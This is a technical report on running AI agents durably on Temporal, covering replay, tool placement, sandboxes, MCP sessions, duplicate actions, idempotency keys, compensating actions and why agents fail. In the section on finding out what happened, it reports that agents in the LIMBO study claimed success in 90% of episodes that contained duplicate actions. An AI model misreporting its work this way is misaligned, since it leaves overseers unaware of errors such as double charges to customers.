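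This hardly matters when each step is a payment or a model call that takes seconds, but it matters more for a program with thousands of very short steps. Developers can combine many short steps into one activity, which takes less time and records fewer events. But if a worker crashes near the end of that activity, the next attempt repeats all the steps unless the activity has saved its progress in a heartbeat.

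Recovery adds delay too, mostly from waiting for a time limit to run out. Shorter limits speed up recovery, but they also make the server more likely to treat a slow worker as failed and start a second attempt while the first is still running.

The event history also holds another copy of the customer's data, such as the address and bill for the pizza order. A company that has to delete personal data on request must account for these copies, even if it encrypts them. Temporal recommends keeping large files out of the history and in separate storage that the workflow's activities can read.

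## How does an AI agent run on Temporal?

Temporal runs an agent's loop as a workflow and each call to the language model as an activity. This separation lets the agent use a model that can return different answers to the same question, even though workflow code has to produce the same commands whenever a worker replays it.

### The model's answer as a recorded result

The model's answers can vary without disrupting replay because they are activity results, like the distance in the pizza order, and replay reads those results from the event history. If the model first answered with a request to search for flights, the code receives that same request during replay and reaches the same point without contacting the model.

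The agent loop in Davis (2025), *Production-ready agents with the OpenAI Agents SDK + Temporal*, has two activities. The first sends the conversation to the model. If the model has finished, the loop ends. Otherwise, the second activity runs the tool the model chose, and the loop starts again. Two runs with the same question can take different steps, but replaying a run reproduces the steps it took.

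If a worker crashes during a model call, the history contains no answer, so Temporal retries the call and may get a different one. This doesn't harm the agent's work, because the workflow acts only on recorded answers, so no tool has run on the lost one. But the customer may have to pay for both calls. Losing a tool call's result can be more serious, since the tool may already have charged a card.

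### One question to a weather agent

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents. A developer gives an agent instructions and a list of tools, and a component called the Runner runs the loop. In mid-2025 OpenAI made the Runner replaceable, and Temporal wrote a version that turns each model call into an activity. To use it, the developer adds Temporal's plugin to the worker and puts the agent inside a workflow.

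Davis, who works for Temporal, demonstrated the process in a conference workshop, *Building Durable, Production-Ready Agents with OpenAI SDK and Temporal* (2025). She asked an agent whether there were any weather alerts at her current location. It had three tools, none of which could answer the question alone, and it proceeded as follows:

1. The workflow requested a model call. A worker sent the model the question, the instructions and descriptions of the tools.
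2. The model asked for the tool that finds the computer's internet address. Temporal recorded that answer, and the workflow requested the tool as an activity.
3. The tool returned the address. The loop added the model's request and the tool's result to the conversation and called the model again.
4. The model asked for a tool that finds which state an address is in. On the next call, it asked for that state's weather alerts.
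5. A fourth model call turned the result into a reply, and the workflow ended.

The agent located the computer in New York and found no alerts. This took four model calls and three tool calls. Each call is an activity that adds six events to the run's history, so with the events that open and close the run, the history would have about 47 events.

Davis then asked the question again and killed the only worker during the second model call. Temporal's web page still showed the run as open. When she restarted the worker, the run continued with the first model answer and the internet address intact. That run used a loop she had written by hand, and a later one on the Agents SDK also continued after an interruption. These were easy cases, because repeating a model call or a weather lookup changes nothing in the outside world.

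Davis estimated that Temporal adds tens of milliseconds to each activity. That is little compared with a model call lasting several seconds, but it may be too long for some applications that need very fast replies.

The integration also supports jobs with several agents. One agent can hand a conversation to another or use another agent as a tool, and every agent's model calls become activities. A research demonstration from Temporal uses separate agents to plan, search and write, and runs many searches at once. If searches slow the job, the customer can add workers without changing the agents.

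### Where tools run

Model calls always run as activities in this integration, but tools don't. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* describes three arrangements:

| Kind of tool | Where it runs | Suitable use | During replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity-backed tool | On a worker, as an activity | Database queries, emails, payments | The workflow reads the recorded result |
| Ordinary function tool | On a worker, inside the workflow | Calculations | The function runs again |
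| OpenAI-hosted tool | At OpenAI, during the model call | Web search, image generation | The workflow reads the model's recorded answer |

Ordinary function tools are the easiest to get wrong. A function that queries a database may work in an agent without Temporal. If the developer moves that agent into a workflow without changing the tool, Temporal doesn't record the query's result, so the query runs again on every replay and may return something different. To prevent this, the developer has to turn the function into an activity and pass it to the agent with the `activity_as_tool` helper.

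Someone moving an existing agent to Temporal has to check each of its tools, although the 2025 launch post promised reliability "without adding any extra complexity". Some tools may need rewriting, because an activity-backed tool gets only a copy of the agent's shared data and can't change the original.

Hosted tools don't need that work, but they run in the same activity as the model call that uses them. If the call fails after OpenAI has finished a web search, Temporal retries the whole call, and the search may run again. The integration doesn't support the SDK's tools for controlling a local shell or a computer screen, because they depend on one local process staying alive throughout.

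### Waiting for approval

An agent that needs a manager's approval can wait for days without any worker keeping its workflow in memory. When the answer arrives, a worker rebuilds the run by replay.

The SDK can call an approval function before the agent uses a tool on an outside server that OpenAI contacts on the agent's behalf. This function runs inside the workflow, so it can wait for a person's decision. Temporal's example logs each request and approves it automatically, so a developer who copies it still has to add a way for a person to decide, such as a web page with "approve" and "reject" buttons.

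### Long conversations

An agent's event history can grow much faster than its conversation. Temporal records the input to each activity, and a model call usually takes the whole conversation so far as input. If each model call and its tool result together add 5 KB of text, the tenth call records about 50 KB of input and the hundredth about 500 KB. The inputs alone reach the 50 MB limit after about 140 calls, when the conversation is only 700 KB long.

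Temporal's customer-service example handles this with Continue-as-New. When the server suggests a fresh history, the workflow finishes processing any messages it has already received, then starts a new run with the conversation, the current agent's name and the agent's shared data as input. The conversation must still fit within the 2 MB input limit, so a very long one has to be shortened or stored separately. Temporal's *Python SDK Changelog* lists a pre-release feature that keeps large inputs and results in outside storage and puts only short references in the history.

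Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, stores its agents' conversations outside the workflow. In *What we've learned building cloud agents*, Ma writes that this separate store also sends updates to the user's screen. If a step fails after the user has seen part of an answer, the screen goes back to the start of that answer and shows the new attempt. Cursor also replaced its "eternal" workflows with shorter ones that each finish a single task, which made it easier to release new code.

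### Sandboxes

A coding agent needs somewhere to run commands and edit files, preferably a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. OpenAI added sandboxes to its SDK in April 2026, and Temporal released an extension for them the next day. Each command, file read and file write is a separate activity. The workflow also stores what it needs to reconnect to the sandbox, so a new worker can continue in the same sandbox.

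*Introducing Temporal and agentic sandboxes* (Ruhe and Steving, 2026) presents a coding agent that can wait seconds or weeks between messages. A user can move its files from a sandbox on a laptop to a rented one, or copy the session and try two approaches in parallel. Ruhe and Steving describe waiting as free, and the workflow uses no computing time while it waits, but a rented sandbox can still cost money unless the application shuts it down and restores the files later.

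If the sandbox fails, replaying the workflow can't recreate its files, so recovery depends on a saved copy. The Agents SDK can make these copies without Temporal. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* explains that the SDK can restore an agent's state in a fresh container and continue from the last checkpoint.

The simplest sandbox in Temporal's examples runs commands on the worker's own machine, without real isolation. It also gives the agent a copy of the worker's settings, which can include the key to the customer's OpenAI account. Temporal recommends this sandbox only for development with trusted prompts.

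### Release status

As of November 2026, Temporal's documentation gives these parts of the Python integration different levels of readiness:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent loop, model calls and tools | Version 1.0.0, with no preview label |
| Sandboxes | Pre-release |
| Streaming answers as the model writes them | Experimental |
| Tracing through OpenTelemetry, a standard monitoring system | Public preview |

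The changelog differs slightly. It lists the sandbox extension as a public preview since 16 April 2026, and its only entry for the core integration is the public preview of 30 July 2025. The core integration is probably ready for general use, given its version number and the missing preview label, but customers should expect changes to the other parts.

Temporal offers a similar integration for TypeScript. Temporal's *Integrations* also lists LangGraph and Google ADK, two other frameworks for building agents.

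### Tool servers that keep sessions

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, to connect to outside tools and data. A separate program called an MCP server provides the tools. Temporal can record the agent's requests and the server's replies, but it can't save what the server holds in memory.

Suppose an agent tells a server to set its location to Paris and then asks for the weather without naming the city. The second request works only if the server has kept the location. The September 2026 version of Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* supported such servers with a dedicated worker that kept the connection open for the whole run. If that worker failed, Temporal could not recreate the session. The workflow received an error, and the developer had to write the recovery code. Setting the location again would be easy, but repeating every earlier request could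 duplicate an order.

The version of MCP published on 28 July 2026 removed sessions, so each request now has to contain everything the server needs to handle it. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) gives the example of a shopping basket. The server creates a basket and returns its ID, and the model includes that ID in each later request. On Temporal, the ID is part of a recorded tool result, so it survives a worker crash.

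Version 1.0.0 of Temporal's integration therefore discourages the old session feature and replaces it with a single method for connecting to MCP servers. But the server has to store the basket safely, because an ID is useless if the basket is lost. Temporal still warns that its durability "does not extend to MCP servers".

### What resuming saves

The value of resuming depends heavily on how many steps an agent takes. Suppose a job has *n* steps, and each attempt at a step has a probability *p* of ending in a crash. If the program saves each finished step, it needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts per step on average, or *n*/(1 − *p*) for the whole job.

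Without saved progress, a crash sends the agent back to the first step. Let *A*ₖ be the average number of step attempts needed to finish *k* steps. The agent must first finish *k* − 1 steps and then attempt the next one. With probability *p*, that attempt crashes and the agent has to start all *k* steps over. So *A*ₖ = *A*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + *pA*ₖ, which gives an average of ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p* attempts for *n* steps.

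The table compares the two methods when *p* is 0.5%, and adds a program that saves its progress only once every 50 steps:

| Steps in the job | Restart from the beginning | Save every 50 steps | Save every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 attempts | 57 attempts | 50 attempts |
| 200 | 345 | 228 | 201 |
| 1,000 | About 29,900 | About 1,140 | 1,005 |

Restarting after a crash adds little work to a 50-step job but is impractical for a 1,000-step one, because the agent would need to complete 1,000 steps in a row, which happens in fewer than 1% of tries. The result depends heavily on the crash rate. At 0.1% instead of 0.5%, restarting the 1,000-step job takes about 1,720 step attempts, compared with 1,001 for resuming.

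But a program can avoid most of this repeated work without Temporal. In the 1,000-step job, a checkpoint every 50 steps avoids more than 99% of the extra attempts that restarting from the beginning would cause. A developer could save the conversation and files at each checkpoint and have another program restart the agent after a crash. Temporal's remaining advantage is that it handles the saving, restarting, timers and retries itself.

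The calculation assumes that crashes are independent and equally likely at every step, that all steps cost the same, and that saving and restarting cost nothing. It also assumes that a restarted agent needs the same number of steps, though it might need more or fewer. In practice, crashes often cluster, for example when a data centre has an outage. Later model calls also tend to cost more because the conversation is longer, so counting attempts understates the money wasted by a crash near the end.

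### What customers run

Of the companies running agents on Temporal, Cursor has given the most detailed account. Its cloud agents work on their own virtual machines, often for hours. At first, any available worker could take an agent and run its loop until the job was done. The early beta was often only about 90% reliable, and Ma credits the move to Temporal with raising that above 99%.

Ma doesn't define reliability here. If it means the share of runs that finish without a crash, then by the formula above, restarting every failed run at 90% reliability would have taken only about 5% more steps than resuming. The greater benefit of resuming would then have been to users, one in ten of whom would otherwise have lost their agent's work.

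Cursor now runs more than 50 million Temporal actions a day across more than 7 million workflows. If both figures cover the same day, that is about seven actions per workflow, which fits Cursor's move to short workflows. Cloud agents write more than 40% of the code changes that Cursor's own engineers merge.

Replit's engineers described their system in a customer story published by Temporal. Replit launched its coding agent in September 2024 with recovery code it had written itself, looked at Temporal that November and moved most of the system to it in a couple of weeks. Each agent has its own workflow, and the workflow's unique ID prevents two agents from running in the same user session. The workflow starts and stops the agent, and can pause it until the user gives consent. Replit also uses Temporal for work that doesn't need an agent, such as publishing customers' applications and renewing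 their web addresses.

OpenAI's best-documented use of Temporal is for image generation. ChatGPT's image feature attracted 100 million new users in its first week in 2025, far more than OpenAI had planned for. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Willison, 2025) summarizes an interview in which two OpenAI engineering heads said the system used Temporal and queued free users' requests at busy times.

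At Temporal's own conference in May 2026, OpenAI engineer Kshitij Wadhwa spoke about the company's wider use of Temporal. According to a summary of an OpenAI talk in ZenML's *Scaling Agentic Workflows with Temporal Cloud*, about a billion images a week go through Temporal workflows. OpenAI has more than 1,000 types of workflow, and its use of Temporal grew 60-fold in a year. These workflows also manage infrastructure, fetch data and run business processes, so the growth doesn't reflect demand for agents alone.

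OpenAI had to write a good deal of its own software to reach that scale. At first, teams took one or two weeks to start using Temporal, partly because they had to set up workers, encryption and monitoring. Four engineers built tools that cut this to less than a day. OpenAI also automatically replays old histories against each proposed change instead of using Temporal's Worker Versioning, which fits poorly with the way OpenAI releases code.

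Salesforce uses Temporal in Agentforce Grid, where a user can ask a model to fill in a column for thousands of rows. In *Building Reliable Production AI with Durable Workflows*, Golbaz reports a load test with ten simultaneous users and 200 rows per worksheet. Columns failed about 90% of the time on the old system and never on Temporal. The new system saves its progress after each row and resumes at the first unfinished one.

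The old system repeated finished work whenever it retried, so the test mostly shows the value of saving progress at all. Golbaz also warns that the numbers come from an internal test and "should be reviewed before external publication", a note that Salesforce apparently published by mistake.

Other AI companies use Temporal for long jobs whose steps are largely fixed. HeyGen, which generates videos of talking avatars, replaced its own job system with Temporal, as Zhao (2026) explains in *How Temporal Powers Workflows at HeyGen*. One video passes through speech generation, animation, captioning and several other services. The investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also names Anthropic, Lovable and Abridge as companies that rely on Temporal, but doesn't explain what they use it for.

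## Can a recovered agent carry out the same action twice?

A recovered agent can carry out the same action twice. Suppose an agent pays $400 for a flight. The payment company charges the card, but the worker running the payment activity crashes before it can report the result to Temporal's server. The event history contains the scheduled payment but no result, just as it would if the worker had crashed before contacting the payment company. When the activity's time limit expires, the server queues another attempt, which charges the customer a second $400.

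Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes this case and gives duplicate charges as the likely harm. Temporal promises the workflow one result from a retried activity, but the activity's code may run partway several times. The same problem can occur without a crash. If the payment company's reply is lost in the network, the activity times out and Temporal retries it.

### At least once or at most once

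Exactly-once execution means that each required side effect happens once. Temporal can't guarantee this for outside services, so developers have to risk either repeating an action or missing it. Under the default retry policy, an activity runs at least once. In *What is idempotency?*, a post on Temporal's blog, Tenzer and Smith (2024) explain that limiting an activity to one attempt makes it run at most once, which can mean not at all.

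| When the worker crashes | At least once | At most once |
|---|---|---|
| Before the charge | One charge, after a retry | No charge |
| After the charge but before reporting it | Two charges | One charge |

With at-most-once execution, the workflow receives the same timeout error in both rows, so a person or another program has to find out whether the customer paid. At-most-once execution is still the better choice when repeating an action does more harm than missing it, as with a marketing email.

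AWS's durable execution software offers the same choice and also defaults to at-least-once. Its at-most-once setting applies to each retry separately, so a step can still run again unless the developer also turns off retries. An agent can also repeat an action despite a one-attempt limit. If the workflow passes the timeout error to the model, the model may generate another payment request, which Temporal treats as a new activity with its own attempt.

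### What researchers have proved about replay

Temporal can guarantee one recorded result because its server controls the database that holds the event history. Microsoft's Durable Functions, which was built on Abbas's earlier framework, relies on the same idea. *Durable Functions*, a 2021 paper by Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues, proves what the product guarantees and under which assumptions.

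They compared an ideal system, in which nothing fails and every step runs once, with a more realistic one. In the realistic system, unreliable workers run the code, and a durable store keeps each workflow's state, *x*, and the messages waiting for it, *g*. A worker reads *x* and *g*, runs the code until it has to wait, and produces a new state, *x*′, and outgoing messages, *g*′. It then tries to save *x*′ and *g*′ to the store in one indivisible operation, which succeeds only if the state is still *x* and the messages in *g* are still waiting.

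Two workers may run the same piece of work, perhaps because one was slow and the system assumed it had failed. The first to save its result changes the state, so the store rejects the other's save. Burckhardt and colleagues used this to prove that every run of the unreliable system looks from outside like a possible run of the ideal one.

They also proved that the store can keep histories instead of states without changing how the system behaves. The proof holds only if the workflow code is deterministic. The small formal language used in the proof guarantees this, but an ordinary programming language doesn't.

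The proofs exclude calls to external services, because an outsider can see when such a call happens twice. *Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (2021) identifies the underlying assumption that everything observable sits in a single store, which can update it all at once. A card company keeps its records in a different store, so the guarantee doesn't cover the double charge for the flight.

A later proof, in *Accompanist* (2026), has a similar condition. It covers programs that describe several communicating processes together, and shows that a run with restarts is equivalent to one without them, but only if repeating a step does no harm and the message queue survives crashes.

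None of these proofs covers Temporal's code, but its design is similar enough to that of Durable Functions for the same reasoning to apply. The proofs also assume that nobody edits the program between the crash and the recovery. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) notes that existing durable execution systems replay a fixed program, which leaves open which edits are safe in general.

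### Idempotency keys

The usual way to prevent a second charge is to ensure that a repeated request has no further effect. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but charging a customer $400 is not.

An idempotency key, a label the activity sends with the payment request, can make the charge safe to repeat. The payment company stores the key with the charge and doesn't charge the card again if another request arrives with the same key. If the company also returns the original result, the second attempt at the flight payment can report success to Temporal, and the customer pays $400.

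Temporal suggests combining the workflow's run ID with the activity's ID to form an idempotency key, which stays the same across retries and differs for every other activity. But Temporal can't prevent a repeated action if the outside service doesn't enforce the key.

The service also has to save the key and the charge together. In Tenzer and Smith's example, a single database transaction takes the money from the account and adds the key to a table that rejects duplicates. If the service saved the key first and crashed before recording the charge, it would ignore the retry and never take the payment.

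Keys also can't expire too early. Tenzer and Smith suggest deleting old keys once no duplicate can still arrive, but Temporal sets no limit on retries by default. If a payment company deleted keys after a day, it could charge a card again when an activity retried after a two-day outage.

The suggested key also doesn't always prevent an agent from paying twice. If someone resets a workflow to a point before the payment, the new run has a new run ID, so the repeated payment gets a new key. The key also changes if the model asks for the same payment a second time. A key based on the purpose of the payment, such as the trip number and the flight, would stay the same in both cases.

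A key can also be too broad. Tenzer and Smith imagine a shop that identifies orders by the buyer, address, item and quantity. A customer who buys scissors and loses them can't order another pair until the shop's record of the first order expires. They recommend creating the key where the request begins, for example in the buyer's browser when it creates the shopping cart.

### How often agents repeat actions

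*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, September 2026) is the largest test of how agents handle this problem. Li, who works at Microsoft, built LIMBO, a simulated workplace in which agents charge customers, send emails, publish posts, open tickets, edit a database and deploy software. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models but did not test Temporal. Most episodes used a simple agent loop, and the rest used one of three existing harnesses (programs that run a model as an agent), which were GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

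LIMBO can disrupt an action in twelve ways, from a temporary refusal to a request that arrives twice. A ledger records every real effect, so the grading doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Li counted any extra effect as a duplicate, even if the agent later reversed it. The main results cover eight models, six classed as frontier and two as weaker, and exclude a ninth because it completed only 87% of its episodes.

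| What happened to the request | What the agent received | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted but reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

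After a timeout, the frontier models usually checked the service's records before trying again. This worked well when the action had already happened. If the request was still pending, they found no record of it and sent another, and both took effect.

When the network delivered a request twice, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check anything, so the duplicate rate was almost the same for every frontier model. The 74% mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's tools were unsafe to repeat, and a different set of tools would give a different figure.

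Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each part of the system. For faults that an immediate check could resolve, the choice of model accounted for 53%. For requests that were in flight or delivered twice, the design of the tool accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The harness made little difference. With the same models, duplicate rates were 27% to 30% for the three existing harnesses and 26% for the simple loop.

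These rates cover only what happens after a fault, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in normal use. Fault-free episodes produced no duplicates. But the instructions told agents to do everything exactly once, which a real user might not say. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve and from 58% to 71% for requests still in flight.

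### Keys and automatic retries in LIMBO

In LIMBO's standard version, only customer charges and posts to one social platform accepted keys. Li then added an optional key to every action that was unsafe to repeat and retested four models. The duplicate rate across all faults fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for requests in flight, and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice.

The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without help. Every remaining duplicate came from an agent that sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. Li suggests that the harness use one fixed key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

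In the standard version, adding a layer that automatically retried failed requests before the errors reached the model cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. Each lost reply led to a duplicate action, because even the strongest models had no chance to check whether the action had already gone through.

Like that layer, Temporal by default retries a failed tool activity before the model receives an error. LIMBO's result is therefore a warning against putting a payment tool without a key into an activity with the default settings. An activity that sends the same key on every attempt is closer to LIMBO's version with keys everywhere, where agents did well. For a service that doesn't accept keys, a developer can allow only one attempt and have the workflow check the result or ask a person.

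### Why checking first can fail

For services without keys, Tenzer and Smith recommend trying the action, checking whether it worked and trying again if it didn't. Their example creates a ticket, waits 15 seconds if there was an error, and then looks for the ticket. If the original request takes 90 seconds to go through, the check finds nothing and the program creates a second ticket.

Tenzer and Smith point out a similar flaw in activities that check before they act. If a slow attempt to create a user account overlaps with its retry, each can find no account and create one.

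Li proved that checking cannot fully solve this without a limit on how long a request can stay in flight. Suppose a request without a key times out. It may be lost, or it may be slow and take effect later. Until a slow request takes effect, the agent cannot tell it from a lost one by checking.

If the request is lost, the agent can finish the job only by sending another. Suppose it always does so within time *T*. Now suppose the request is slow instead, and *δ* is longer than *T* plus any delay before new records become visible. The agent has the same information as if the request had been lost, so it sends another. The original request then also takes effect, and the action happens twice.

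An agent can avoid this result by leaving the job unfinished and asking someone. In LIMBO, when agents had no way to check an action, they asked a simulated human operator in 87% of episodes. Their duplicate rate was 13%, compared with about 30% for unsafe actions they could check.

Waiting also works if the service never takes longer than a known time. When every slow request in LIMBO took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave 99% exactly-once success. Li then varied the delay from 40 seconds to two hours:

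| Method | Exactly-once success | Average simulated time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Check immediately | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every action, attached by the harness | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Li proves that keys are enough, assuming that the service eventually answers, remembers the key and returns the original result when a request is repeated. The agent keeps sending the request with the same key until the service confirms it, so the service acts at least once. It acts at most once because every copy of the request, including any still in flight, has that key.

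### Finding out what happened

Agents rarely reported their duplicate actions. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes in LIMBO's main experiment that contained at least one, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Preventing a repeat doesn't by itself show whether the action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected faults into an agent system built for the study, running 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. In 200 comparisons involving crashes or repeated requests, the full system never duplicated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times.

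Xu then kept the keys and the action log but stopped the system from checking with the outside service after a crash. The system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after an action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. This is partly because it doesn't resend unfinished actions. A program that resends with the same key can determine this from the reply, as in Li's proof.

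With its extra protection, Xu's full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. Xu didn't measure how much each safeguard contributed, and the trials reused only 24 constructed cases, so the figure may not apply to other systems.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more cautious experimental system for running agents. If a crash leaves an action unconfirmed, the system marks the outcome as unknown. It can ask the outside service for a receipt if the service supports this, but it doesn't simply repeat the action. The task may then need a person's attention, whereas Temporal by default would retry automatically.

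### When the model writes a different request

Keys prevent duplicates only if the retry uses the same key, and an agent might write a different request when it retries. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found reports of repeated or otherwise faulty tool actions in all of them. None enforced exactly-once execution when an agent called a tool. The survey didn't include Temporal, and it relied on users' reports, which show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

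Many of these products can return an agent to an earlier saved point. The model then writes its next request again, perhaps with a new reference number, and the outside service treats it as a new order. In a small test with one model and simulated services, Zheng and colleagues found that restoring the agent led to a duplicate in all ten trials, while ten trials without a restore produced none. They propose recording irreversible actions and checking later requests against that record, but they had not built the system.

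Temporal avoids the most direct form of this problem because a retried payment activity gets the model's recorded request. The model can still write a new request after a reset or an error, so having the developer's code create the key is safer than letting the model do it.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) ran controlled tests on five agent frameworks, again without Temporal. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated finished work after a crash but not after a pause for approval. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. No two frameworks behaved alike in every test, so a developer who moves an agent from one to another can't assume that its payments are still safe from being repeated.

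Khan also had several processes resume the same paused approval at once. In most of these tests, the approved action ran once for each process, even though a person had approved it only once. On Temporal, every approval message for a run goes into one event history, so the workflow code can ignore any after the first, but the developer has to write that check.

### Undoing an action

Sometimes an agent has to undo a successful action because a later step fails. If it buys a flight and then can't find a hotel, it may need to cancel the flight. Engineers handle this with a pattern called a saga, in which each step has a compensating action that undoes it. If the job fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the steps it has finished, usually in reverse order.

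On Temporal, compensating actions can be ordinary activities. Planning them is harder with an agent, because the developer doesn't know in advance which steps the model will take. One solution is to pair each tool with another that reverses it, and have the workflow keep a list of what it may need to undo.

A saga can't erase the effects of an action. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) point out in *Tracking State Footprints* that an outside effect can be visible to others immediately, before any later step reveals a problem. A refund returns the money for a duplicate charge, but the customer's card may already have been declined somewhere else. If the agent has sent an email by mistake, it can only send a correction.

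Compensating actions also need protection against repetition, since they run at least once by default. A refund without an idempotency key could pay the customer twice.

The hardest case is a step whose outcome is unknown. If the hotel booking timed out, there may or may not be a booking to cancel. If the workflow sends a cancellation straight away, the cancellation may arrive before the booking request, leaving the customer with a room. If the hotel accepts idempotency keys, the workflow can resend the booking with the same key until it gets an answer, and then cancel the room.

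## Which agent failures can durable execution prevent?

Durable execution keeps an agent from losing its work when a machine crashes or a service goes down temporarily, but the agent can still choose a bad plan or report success on a job it got wrong. How much Temporal can improve agents' reliability therefore depends on why they fail, and Abbas has taken a strong position on that question.

### Abbas's claim

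When Temporal (2026) announced its Series D in February, Abbas said agentic AI fails "because the systems around [models] can't handle real-world execution", not because the models are weak. In his view, agents mostly expose old problems, such as keeping track of state and recovering from failures, which he and Fateev had worked on for years. He told GeekWire the same month that the AI boom had put the problem "on steroids". *Investing in Temporal*, by a16z, which led the round, described Temporal's durability as "the difference between a compelling demo and a production system".

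Abbas and a16z both profit if customers believe this, and neither gave figures on why agents fail. Their argument is still good. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the machines around it lose power just as often. People also give better models longer jobs, which have more steps where an interruption can happen. So as models improve, interruptions cause a growing share of failures.

Suppose an agent has a job of 200 steps. Each step has a 0.1% chance of an interruption that ends the run unless the software can recover. There is also some chance at each step that the model makes a mistake that ruins the job:

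| Chance of a ruinous mistake at each step | Jobs that succeed without recovery | Jobs that succeed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 98% |

Recovery prevents about nine in ten failures with the strongest model but few with the weakest, because the weakest agent has usually ruined the job before anything interrupts it. Abbas's claim can therefore be true of a new model even if it was false of the previous one. The calculation assumes that agents never correct their own mistakes and that nobody restarts a failed run.

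Faults in the surrounding software can also look like mistakes by the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public collection of failed runs, which includes 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of those 25, the people who labelled the collection blamed one of the other agents, usually the one that browses the web.

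Durable execution alone would not have prevented these failures. Temporal would have recorded the rejected request, but sending the same text again would probably have triggered the same filter. A workflow that included the script's fallback code would have returned the same made-up answer.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also gives Abbas some support. It tested commercial agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, such as screening job applicants and choosing the cheapest parts that meet a specification. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Claude Code but only 53 in Codex, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 39 in Claude Code and 55 in GitHub Copilot. The software around a model clearly matters, but the model mattered at least as much, since the six models run in Claude Code scored between 39 and 64. All of them date from early 2026 or before, so current models would probably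 score higher.

But "the systems around them" includes much more than what Temporal sells. Lu and colleagues identified six kinds of failure in these tasks, and none was a crash or an outage, so an agent that never crashed would have made the same errors. Agents contradicted themselves in long reports, broke the customer's unstated constraints, or delivered reasonable work in a format the customer couldn't use. In one kind of clinical trial task, an agent that misidentified the first day of treatment got the date of every later visit wrong.

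### What recovery does for each kind of failure

Agent failures differ in how much Temporal can do about them without help:

| Failure | What Temporal does | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A worker crashes, or a service goes down for an hour | Resumes the run or retries the step | Nothing, if the step is safe to repeat |
| A tool rejects every request, for example because a password has expired | Retries, and reports the error once it reaches any limit the developer has set | Fix the cause, after which the run can continue |
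| The model makes a bad plan or acts on a false belief | Carries out the plan and records each step | Notice the mistake and go back to a point before it |
| The agent reports success on work that is wrong or unfinished | Records the run as completed | Check the work |

Durable execution was designed to handle interruptions. Temporal says some customers kept operating through major cloud outages without losing data or doing anything by hand, although it doesn't name the customers.

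Temporal can't fix a permanent error, but it can preserve the work completed before it. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati et al., 2026) describes an example from AutoGen, a framework for building agents. An update to OpenAI's client library removed a timeout setting that AutoGen used, and agents' requests to the model began to fail. On Temporal, each affected run would have stalled at its next model call. Once a developer had corrected the code and restarted the workers, the runs could have continued from that call with their earlier steps intact.

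That is valuable if an agent has already worked for three hours, but someone still has to find out why the calls are failing. If the workflow passes a permanent error to the model, the agent may get around it by choosing another tool or correcting a badly written request, though whether it does so sensibly depends on the model.

### What programmers report

The largest comparison of why agents fail gives different answers depending on where the evidence comes from. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, extracted 397 records of failures from research literature and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers report and fix faults in public. The GitHub records came from 229 projects. These are some of the largest differences:

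| Share of failure records | Research literature | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tool or its interface failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The input had the wrong format | 0% | 5.4% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it observed | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| All failures while carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| All failures of reasoning | 27.7% | 10.8% |

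The last two rows group the same records in other ways, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

The GitHub column is the evidence that most favours Abbas, since planning hardly appears in it and failed tools are the largest single category. Even there, Li and colleagues judged avoidable behaviour by the agent mainly responsible for 51.7% of failures, outside conditions for 47.5% and a mixture for the rest. Most of the GitHub failures occurred while an agent was taking an action during a task, and the agent's share of the blame for those was lower, at 39%.

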